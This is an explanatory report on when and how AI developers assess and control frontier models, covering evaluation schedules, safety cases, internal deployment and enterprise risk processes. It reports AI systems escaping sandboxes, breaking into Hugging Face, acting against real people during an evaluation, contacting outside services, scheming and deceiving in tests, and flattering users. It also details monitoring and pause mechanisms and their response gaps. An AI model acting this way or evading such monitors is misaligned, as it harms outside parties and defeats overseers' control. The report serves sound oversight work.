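Suppose a developer has assessed a model at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and will train it to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 16 times as much. Since 16 is 2⁴ and also 4², a check at every doubling gives four more assessments, and a check at every fourfold increase gives two. If the run uses 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, the checks fall on these days:

| Training compute | Day of the run | Every doubling | Every fourfold increase |
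|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 | Check | – |
| 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 40 | Check | Check |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 80 | Check | – |
| 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 160 | Check | Check |

A model can gain a new skill between checks. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. It infers that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less.

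Suppose a hacking skill starts to develop on day 44 and is complete on day 132, over which time compute triples. A developer that checks each time compute doubles would see the skill partly formed on day 80. One that checks each time compute quadruples would find it on day 160, four weeks after it was complete. On either schedule, the developer would not find a skill that developed entirely after day 80 until training was over.

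The last doubling takes 80 days, half the run. Monthly checks would shorten that gap but would be too infrequent at the beginning, because compute quadruples between day 10 and day 40. The developer could instead check after each doubling or after 30 days, whichever comes first. That gives six checks, on days 20, 40, 70, 100, 130 and 160.

Checking a model more often costs more. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* says that drawing out everything a model can do at each doubling is "not a fast or cheap thing to do". Suppose, using invented figures, that each full assessment takes ten days and costs $3 million, and that the developer pauses training until it has the results, leaving chips worth $5 million a day idle. The last check doesn't delay training, because it comes after training has finished.

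- Every doubling: 4 × $3 million + 3 × $50 million = $162 million
- Every fourfold increase: 2 × $3 million + 1 × $50 million = $56 million

Most of the cost of pausing training for tests comes from idle chips, so a developer will want to keep training while the testers work. The results will then describe an older version of the model. If testing takes ten days, the total compute used in training will grow by 50% during a test that starts on day 20, but by only 12.5% during one that starts on day 80.

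A reasonable compromise is to run automated tests often while training continues, and to pause for a full assessment when a score nears a threshold or before the model gets new tools. The thresholds still need a safety margin. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* warns that no small team, however skilled, can find everything the public will find after release.

### The incident of July 2026

Scheduled checks measure what a model can do on certain dates. They do not reveal what it does between those dates or prevent it from doing harm during a test. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing its models internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls it the most severe activity of this kind the company has found and attributes it mainly to a research model intended only for internal use.

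OpenAI saw models getting out of their sandbox in late May and let the work continue, according to the company's own account as reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Two employees warned executives about security months before the incident, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

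Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" in a statement quoted in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) and promised a technical report. OpenAI published the report on 26 August with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

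OpenAI did not plan to release the research model, so a risk process that began at release would never have started for it. OpenAI's own *Frontier Governance Framework* had a similar gap, since it covered models deployed outside the company but only some risks from models used inside it. Constantin notes that the EU's rules may not cover the research model either.

The case is weaker evidence about how long before release a developer should start managing risks. OpenAI already had a safety framework and was testing its models, and it saw signs of trouble weeks before the break-in. Starting sooner would have helped only if somebody had stopped the work. OpenAI now thinks that acting on the earlier signs could have prevented the break-in, which is plausible, but the signs are easier to interpret in hindsight. To judge how clear they were in May, outsiders would need to know how often similar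 signs had led to nothing serious.

One incident also can't show how often such harm occurs, since nobody has published the number of tests that ended safely. But there have been others. In August, AI agents took action against real people during a hacking evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this incident as one of several across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September. A test of a dangerous skill therefore needs its own risk assessment before it begins.

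### Training pauses and monitoring

On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while it trained and tested smaller ones. The company cited the July incident and preliminary evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level of hacking ability.

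OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, regardless of plans for its release. Risk management therefore starts early, but it depends on measuring or predicting the model's ability correctly. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained, in remarks reported by Constantin, that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

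The new monitoring is less selective and covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model uses tools, for every model at least as capable as the model Sol. Since 7 August it has also covered all use of Astra with tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

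OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a critical security boundary seems to have failed, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore continue operating for about an hour after the first detection. That is a fast response for an organisation, but it leaves a capable model plenty of time to act.

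This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce outputs, including the many attempts it makes during reinforcement learning. If monitored inference takes up 60% of a run's compute, monitoring adds 12% to the run's total. Constantin's figure of "a fifth of the machine" is therefore too high for any run that also uses compute for other things. The added compute is still far more than the 1% or less that O'Brien and colleagues used to filter training data.

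Assessing risk during training and testing provides uncertain protection. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that many monitoring methods are new and have poorly understood limits, and that some of the most useful ones could work less well as AI develops.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models after, it says, a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training has since resumed without live internet access. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, so deciding to give the order may now take much longer than carrying it out.

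Outsiders quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) mostly welcomed the August pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued that more of the company's researchers would have left without it. But OpenAI needed the second pause only a month after announcing the first, so the first repairs had not been enough.

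### Safety cases for training

The pauses were emergency measures. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for a permanent process under which no frontier reinforcement learning run would continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI is applying the idea earlier, so the argument has to be about the training run.

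The main claim might be that a model will not harm anyone outside the company during the next month of training. The guidelines call for evidence about three parts of the system, as 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, explains for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn:

- **Alignment training**, which is meant to make the model behave as its developers intend. Reviewers should find and repair training tasks that reward cheating, and watch for signs that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.
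- **Containment.** The sandbox and the computers around it need several layers of security, which red teams attack continually.
- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch known kinds of misbehaviour reliably, and the company should keep records that nobody can alter.

After the training team has written its argument, another team member writes a dissent. This person looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The people who want a run to continue are likely to notice the evidence in its favour, so it makes sense to assign somebody else to argue against them. A written dissent is also harder to ignore than a warning emailed to an executive. But the dissenter still works for the company and may want the model to succeed.

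Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

A veto for each reviewer makes the process much more cautious than a majority vote. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and a 10% chance of objecting to a run that is actually safe. If they judge independently, the results are:

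| Rule | Stops a dangerous run | Stops a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can veto | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| Majority vote | 50% | 2.8% |

The veto is better if a dangerous run would do far more damage than a delay. In practice the reviewers read the same documents and answer to the same chief executive, so they will often miss the same flaw, and the benefit will be smaller than in the table.

The third rule covers the time between reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert by a set deadline, the affected run pauses automatically. Under the August procedure, the run continued unless staff acted to stop it. The new rule guards against alerts being missed because they arrive at night or because everybody assumes a colleague is handling them. It would not help if somebody acknowledged the alert and let the run continue. The rule that staff must pause unless they can show an alert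 is false would have been more useful in May, when OpenAI saw the signs and carried on.

The guidelines also hold senior leaders accountable, including in their performance reviews, for the safety case and the response to any incident. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a newly found security flaw, undermines the safety case. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that developers should be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs. Shutting down such a model does not undo its influence on a successor if it wrote the successor's training data or graded its answers.

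### How much a safety case can prove

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. AI developers also lack the measured failure rates that aircraft engineers rely on.

Suppose alignment training, containment and monitoring each have a 10% chance of failing during a run. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But a model that can escape its sandbox may also be able to deceive the monitor. If containment and monitoring always fail together, the chance rises to one in a hundred. A safety case that reported the first figure would then understate the risk tenfold, and the 10% figures would also be guesses.

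A safety case can be useful even without a reliable final estimate of risk. To write one, the training team must state which safeguards it relies on, so that somebody can check them and notice when one stops working.

The more serious weakness is that OpenAI wrote the guidelines, writes each case and decides whether to accept it. Under the guidelines, internal oversight bodies such as its Safety and Security Committee can see the cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. That committee also oversaw the review of the July incident, and outside advisers took part in that review. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that auditors inside the company can see more without creating new security risks, but they may be less independent than outsiders, and frequent audits slow down the teams they examine.

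In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue that safety staff need to be able to disagree openly and work closely with outside experts. OpenAI fired all three in October. Wang had co-led its work on safety cases. They say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and said the firings were not about safety concerns. Whichever account is right, letting staff dissent in writing does little good if they expect to be punished for it.

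Government testers could provide a more independent view. On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge earlier, during development itself. AISI wants to help developers agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards. It is not trying to impose requirements, and could not easily do so. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A tester that needs a company's permission to see the next model may be reluctant to criticise the current one harshly.

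### Shared thresholds for slowing down

A company that pauses also loses time to competitors that carry on. OpenAI said in August that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. If the competitors are less careful, the pause may put a more dangerous developer ahead. Any company acting alone faces this problem, but companies can also use it as an excuse never to pause.

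In September OpenAI wrote that technical work inside individual labs would not be enough, and called for shared standards that include when development should slow or stop. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more able than people) becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

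The first safeguard to check would be how well people can monitor the model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). To help decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, or how badly it predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

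Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Like loss, perplexity is easier to forecast than a score on a hacking test, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. To compare their models, companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text and adjust for differences in how the models split text into tokens. They could reasonably use perplexity to decide when to run a full assessment, but not to replace one.

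The proposal does not specify the first threshold, the evidence needed to pass it or who would judge that evidence. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That description fits the current text, because a limit with no number cannot stop anybody. The proposal could set a real limit if several developers agreed on a threshold and a test, and let somebody outside their companies decide who had passed. They would also have to deal with developers that refused to join, which would gain the most from everyone else's pause.

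## Checks before internal use, before release and afterwards

After training a model, a developer has to decide whether its staff may use it, whether outsiders may use it, and later whether to continue allowing either group to do so. Each decision needs its own evidence because the risks differ. Employees are mostly trustworthy, but they may connect the model to the company's most valuable systems. Some members of the public want to do harm, although they have less access. After release, evidence from real use may contradict the test results.

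### Why a model can be riskier inside the company

Stix and colleagues think companies may never release some of their most advanced systems. They say internal use can differ from public use in the safeguards and permissions a model has, who has access to it, and what it is used for.

Staff may use a model without the filters that protect the public, sometimes for a good reason. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Researchers may also run a model on an unusually large scale. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

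Once OpenAI moves a model from the sandbox into ordinary internal use, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. A coding agent that makes a bad change for a customer may break that customer's software, but inside an AI company it could weaken the monitoring of every other model there.

The work that models do inside a company also matters, because AI companies use models to build later ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that models in heavy internal use could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence the company uses to judge their safety. If nobody checked a model before internal use, the check of a later model before release would rest partly on the unchecked model's work.

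Internal use is safer in other respects. The company knows who the users are and can switch the model off without breaking a customer's product. Google judges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop employees misusing models at its current danger thresholds. That is plausible for misuse, but background checks on employees don't show what the model might do on its own.

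### What to require before staff use a model

Stix and colleagues want companies to test a model for scheming before internal use. A scheming model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Companies would also need controls that work if the tests miss the scheming.

They next recommend a usage policy that sets out who may use which model, and under what conditions. For example, a company might let all staff chat with a new model, a few hundred engineers use it to write code that a colleague reviews, and a dozen testers use an unfiltered version in a sandbox. It would not give the unfiltered version to an engineer who wanted it only for convenience.

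They also propose an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board to supervise these decisions and enforce the policy. Without somebody in charge, colleagues can share access informally until much of the company relies on a model that nobody approved. The company would also brief selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins, and agree emergency plans with governments.

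One objection is that staff sometimes find failures that tests miss, as they did with OpenAI's long-horizon model. A company that banned internal use until it had found every failure would never start using the model. A small trial with narrow permissions answers this objection fairly well. A harder objection is that both bodies would belong to the company, whose managers may want to start using the model quickly.

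OpenAI's current practice resembles parts of this proposal. 日本時事新聞 describes tests, run before a model leaves the sandbox, of its alignment and how easily people can monitor it. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions. Others replay records of employees' coding sessions to see how the new model behaves. These replays are closer to real work than invented exercises are, but they can't cover tasks that nobody has yet given a model.

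OpenAI then applies the same filters against hacking and biological weapons that it applies to public use. By default, employees who use its coding agent must also use Auto-Review, a tool that sends risky actions back to them. Monitors cover all internal use of frontier models and are aimed especially at detecting confidential data leaving the company.

Monitoring helps only if people act on it quickly. In the September incident that led to OpenAI's second pause, monitors detected within 15 minutes that an agent in training had contacted an outside chatbot. A person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours.

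Outsiders have seen little of this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that they have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, although the risk also depends on how the company uses the model internally. It recommends giving independent evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. These evaluators could check whether a safeguard exists and whether it is switched on.

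In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It is too soon to tell whether these organisations can influence a decision when OpenAI would prefer a different outcome.

### Which act requires a completed assessment

Google must assess a new frontier model against its capability thresholds before first deploying it externally. It may make exceptions for low-risk cases, such as giving a few trusted testers access. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it was extending reviews to large internal deployments, but the current framework requires a review only if the use is "high-risk" and the model has reached a threshold for misalignment or for speeding up AI research.

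One weakness of this sequence is that the internal review becomes compulsory only once Google knows that a model has reached the threshold, yet the only fixed deadline for measuring a new model is its first external deployment. Google says that it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, and it may well measure earlier. But frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

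Anthropic works mainly to a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It separately analyses any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, it has 30 days to do this after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research.

Suppose Anthropic's staff begin using a model on 1 March, and the company determines on 1 April that the model is much riskier than its predecessors. The public analysis is due by 1 May, two months after internal use began. An Anthropic executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant deployments based on risk assessments, so the company may have assessed the model in February. But the policy sets no date by which the company must finish an assessment for internal use.

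OpenAI's written process has the earliest checkpoint. As the company described it in November 2026, a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before external release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, and OpenAI's leadership decides. Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so these arrangements may still change.

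| Act | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing development | No fixed assessment | Adequate security once a model reaches a threshold | Safeguards once a model reaches Critical |
| Wider internal use | Public analysis within 30 days of finding much greater risk | Review if the use is high-risk and the model has reached a misalignment or AI research threshold | Safety review |
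| First release | Public analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Assessment against thresholds | Safety review |
| Continued use | Risk Report every three to six months | New assessment after a substantial change | Reassessment if new evidence emerges |

### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy included a stricter commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

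Its main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who asked what sense unilateral commitments made "if competitors are blazing ahead".

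Anthropic still promises to delay in one situation, which is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and some now doubt that any company's safety commitments are worth much. Anthropic's argument has force against a year-long pause, but much less against finishing an assessment before staff use a model, which might take two weeks and would not give a competitor the lead.

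Comparisons with competitors also affect how much risk a company accepts. Google may count a release as adding little danger if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. Anthropic can reason similarly, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on this argument. If every developer makes such comparisons, all of them can release dangerous models while correctly saying that they added little to the danger.

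### How long testing lasts, and on which version

Release exposes a model to users who will deliberately try to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI therefore adds automated attacks and further safety tests, and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outsiders also test its most capable models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains the limits of each.

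The length of testing has varied greatly. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that some testers now had only days. One person who had tested GPT-4 recalled that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation is a good reason to spend less time repeating known tests, but a weaker reason to spend less time looking for dangers that nobody has listed.

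Even seven months did not guarantee that outsiders tested the version that was released. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, worked with an earlier version. OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that the released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The centre's finding that the earlier version was ineffective at these tasks was therefore weaker evidence about the released one.

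Testing an early version can still be very useful. In 2025 an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived so often in Apollo Research's tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to the version's readiness to follow harmful instructions, and changed the training before release. If Apollo had first seen the model a few days before launch, Anthropic would have had little time to retrain it. Ideally, outsiders should test an early version and then the one the developer intends to release.

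Some reviews have changed release dates. According to Not For Private Gain, Zico Kolter, chair of the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified that the committee had formally requested delays twice. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. These cases do not show how often a review should have stopped a release.

### Signs of a late start

A buyer can learn a lot by asking a developer when it set its thresholds, when outsiders first had access, and when the safeguards passed their tests. A developer that sets a threshold after seeing the results can choose one that its model satisfies.

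A change to the rules shortly before launch deserves similar scrutiny. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since it is very hard to protect weights from engineers who work with them. But outsiders could not tell whether it had changed its view of the danger or had run out of time to meet the old standard.

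Google says it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always foresee which will be suitable. This makes sense for the details of a filter, but not for safeguards that take months to build. Google also sets earlier alert thresholds to give itself warning. OpenAI was more cautious in December 2025, planning as though new models could reach its High risk level, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*.

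Outside testers also need time to learn from their first attempts. If a round of testing, analysis and redesign takes two days, a team with five days can complete two rounds, and one with 30 days can complete fifteen. Anthropic asks external reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. However, it has to commission an outside review only if either a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one.

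A developer may finish an assessment weeks before publishing it, so a buyer should ask for the dated records behind the report rather than rely on its publication date.

### Harms that appear only in use

Testing will miss some harms, however early it starts. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulses. The update had done well in tests and in a trial with a small group of users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had no specific test for this behaviour.

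Testers can also miss a harm simply because it is rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 leads to serious harm, and the conversations are independent. The chance of at least one such case in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ:

| Stage | Conversations | Expected harmful cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Internal use | 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Limited release | 1 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |
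| Full release | 1 billion | 10,000 | Practically certain |

A developer that starts with a limited release could find the problem after about ten harmful cases instead of thousands. Even if it notices only one in ten, it has a 63% chance of catching at least one during that stage.

This is the main argument for staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. It could not recall a version once it was published, but the earliest versions were the least capable. A developer that hosts its model can instead begin with fewer users or weaker tools. OpenAI now reserves some of its stronger abilities for vetted security experts and researchers, through its Daybreak and Rosalind programmes.

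Vetting early users protects the public, but it also limits what the developer learns, because vetted users won't behave like criminals. Each stage has to measure possible harms and last long enough for them to appear. The GPT-4o trial showed that users liked the new version but not that its flattery might harm them, and a two-week trial would miss a harm that takes six months to develop. The developer should decide beforehand which results would stop the expansion, or it will be tempted to explain them away.

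Staged release is unsuitable for learning whether a model helps people build biological weapons, because even one case could be catastrophic. Developers have to find this out from tests and expert judgement before anyone outside their organisation has access.

### When to reopen an assessment

An assessment covers a particular version of a model, used with certain tools by certain users. Further training is the most obvious reason to repeat it. Google checks whether a new version is materially more capable than the last version it fully assessed.

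Suppose a developer reassesses a model when its hacking score rises by 10 points, and three updates each add 4 points. The developer would never reassess if it compared each version only with the one before, but comparing each with the last version it assessed would trigger a new assessment at the third update, when the total rise reaches 12 points. This second method would catch much of the gradual change that worries Kwon and Casper. However, Google repeats the full assessment only if it believes the new abilities could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, which leaves it some discretion.

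New tools can change a model's risk as much as training can. A model that can only suggest a bank transfer becomes more dangerous when it can make one. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must update its legal risk documents if new integrations raise the risk. A developer could sensibly go further and reassess the risk before granting any new kind of permission, such as sending email or spending money.

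Incidents, including those that did no damage, should also reopen an assessment. If a monitor blocks a model from sending out confidential files, the model has still tried to leak them. OpenAI says it investigates failed safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure.

Users may also learn to get more from a model that has not changed. Google tries to anticipate this by testing with the tools and computing power that later systems are likely to use. After release, a developer should repeat its tests with the best methods users have found and watch for growing misuse. OpenAI looks for patterns across several accounts, which can reveal an attack that seems harmless in any single conversation.

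All these triggers depend on somebody noticing the change, so a developer also needs a fixed deadline for review, such as Anthropic's three-to-six-month limit. It then has to decide what to do with the model during the new assessment. If it hosts the model, it can switch off a new tool, restrict access or go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It should keep the previous version ready to run and check beforehand that customers' products will still work with it.

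## Adapting a company's risk process to AI

An AI developer seldom has to invent a process for these reviews. Most large companies already have managers responsible for particular risks, a committee that discusses them and a budget for reducing them, and they can use the same process for AI. But ordinary enterprise risk management (ERM) often starts once a project is under way and mostly covers losses to the company itself. For AI, a company has to start earlier and also consider harm to others.

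### How companies ordinarily manage risk

Many companies base their enterprise risk management (ERM) on ISO 31000 or on a framework from COSO, a body sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) describes ERM as part of choosing and carrying out a strategy. COSO stresses that ERM is neither a department nor a list of risks, although many employees will think of it as one or the other.

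A supermarket chain's board, for example, first agrees on the company's risk appetite, the kind and amount of risk it will take to reach its goals. The chain may be willing to lose money on new shops but not to sell unsafe food. It then sets risk tolerances within that appetite, such as the highest temperature chicken may reach in storage.

Managers then list the main risks in a risk register, with a score and an owner for each. At the mining company Rio Tinto, the owner of a risk oversees the people who run the individual safeguards and reports on how well they are doing. In the supermarket, the head of logistics might own the risk of food spoiling, while a warehouse manager checks the fridges.

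Auditors divide these responsibilities into three lines. The first line, the managers who run the business, are responsible for managing its risks. The second line, risk and compliance specialists, help those managers and challenge their judgements. The third line, internal auditors, check independently whether the first two are doing their jobs, and report to the board.

Risk staff typically update the register every quarter and send the board a summary. Under ISO 31000, senior managers are accountable for managing risk and the board for overseeing them. COSO also expects boards to challenge the company's strategy and risk appetite, and to approve executives' pay. Pay matters because an executive who gets a bonus for launching on time has a reason to play down a risk.

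In practice, ERM often produces documents that change nothing. *From Guidance to Action* (Luttenton, Samp and Stone, 2026), a paper that COSO commissioned, reports a worldwide survey of risk managers from January 2026. Nearly all (98%) thought ERM should play a more strategic role, but only 7% of programmes were fully integrated into strategy decisions. For 54% of programmes, the most common view among colleagues was that ERM was a compliance or assurance function. The survey was about ERM in general, but it suggests that a company can add AI to its risk register without changing any of its decisions.

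### What has to change, and when

Companies often add a project to the risk register when somebody asks for a large budget or signs a contract. For AI, a company should open an entry as soon as somebody proposes to train a model, buy one, or use an existing one for a new task. The first version can be half a page, but it should name an owner and list the system's purpose, the people it could hurt, and what is still unknown.

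COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) adds to this stage the question of whether the job needs generative AI. A program that follows fixed rules may do it more reliably. This question is easier to raise while the project is still a proposal than after the company has signed a three-year contract.

Each AI tool also needs a named owner, who COSO says should be responsible for the results and have the authority to change the tool. Finding one owner can be hard in an AI company, where one team trains the model, another connects it to customers' data and a third runs the sandbox. Before training or buying a system, the company should make one executive accountable for the risk and give each safeguard its own owner.

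A company has to turn its board's risk appetite into limits that staff can use. Luttenton and colleagues suggest checking whether a manager can apply a limit to a real decision in under a minute. "No AI agent may pay out more than $10,000 without a person's approval" passes this test, but "We have a low appetite for AI risk" does not. The company also has to specify what happens when it reaches each limit.

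A quarterly review is too slow on its own, because a developer that updates a model every week will change it 13 times between reviews. COSO advises companies to update the register whenever the model, its data or its settings change, and to reassess the risk before a change affects operations. Prompts count as settings, since changing "draft a refund" to "issue a refund" in a chatbot's standing instructions can let it spend money. COSO therefore advises companies to keep old versions of prompts, require approval for changes and be ready to restore earlier versions.

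As during training, automated tests can cover the smaller changes between full assessments. The company still needs regularly scheduled reviews, because a model's performance can decline even when nobody has changed anything. COSO gives the example of a sales forecasting model. If its errors exceed a limit for two periods in a row, the company retrains it or returns to an earlier version.

The company also has to count harm to outsiders in its ordinary risk register. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard technique called risk-bearing capacity, which measures how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability. This helps a company decide how much cash to keep, but it works badly as a limit on danger to other people because it lets a richer company take bigger risks with their safety.

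A risk register should give a range when nobody knows the probability. Many companies multiply a score for likelihood by a score for impact and plot the result on a coloured chart. Luttenton and colleagues object that this describes the average outcome, while many important decisions depend on the rare, very bad ones. They also describe managers bargaining over the scores because nobody wants to be responsible for a risk in the red corner of the chart. Luttenton and colleagues would replace the score with a few scenarios, including one bad enough to force a change of plan, and a note of what would widen the range.

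Finally, somebody outside the project needs the power to stop it. In ordinary ERM, risk specialists usually advise and the business decides, which is reasonable when the business bears the loss. When an AI system could seriously harm other people, the head of risk or an engineer on duty should be able to stop it immediately, and restarting it should take approval from someone more senior. A mistaken stop usually only causes a delay. If people depend on the system, for example to sort emergency calls, the company also has to prepare another way of doing the work.

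The board also has to be reachable between quarterly meetings, since a company can train, test and release an update in that time. The board can delegate urgent decisions to a small committee. Luttenton and colleagues would start each board report with what has changed and what the directors need to decide, and put the full risk register in an appendix.

### A register entry that ranks the risk too low

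In an invented example, a software company plans to train an AI agent that will install updates on its customers' computers. If the agent installed a faulty or malicious update on all of them at once, shops and clinics would have to close. The company puts the chance of this at 1% a year and the harm to others at $500 million. Its contracts limit what customers can claim, so it would pay only $20 million of that.

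- Expected yearly harm to society: 1% × $500 million = $5 million
- Expected yearly loss to the company: 1% × $20 million = $200,000

The company's register ranks risks by its own expected loss. The table adds the total harm, including the company's share:

| Risk | Yearly chance | Loss to the company | Expected loss to the company | Total harm | Expected total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product launch slips | 30% | $5 million | $1.5 million | $5 million | $1.5 million |
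| Main supplier fails | 10% | $8 million | $0.8 million | $8 million | $0.8 million |
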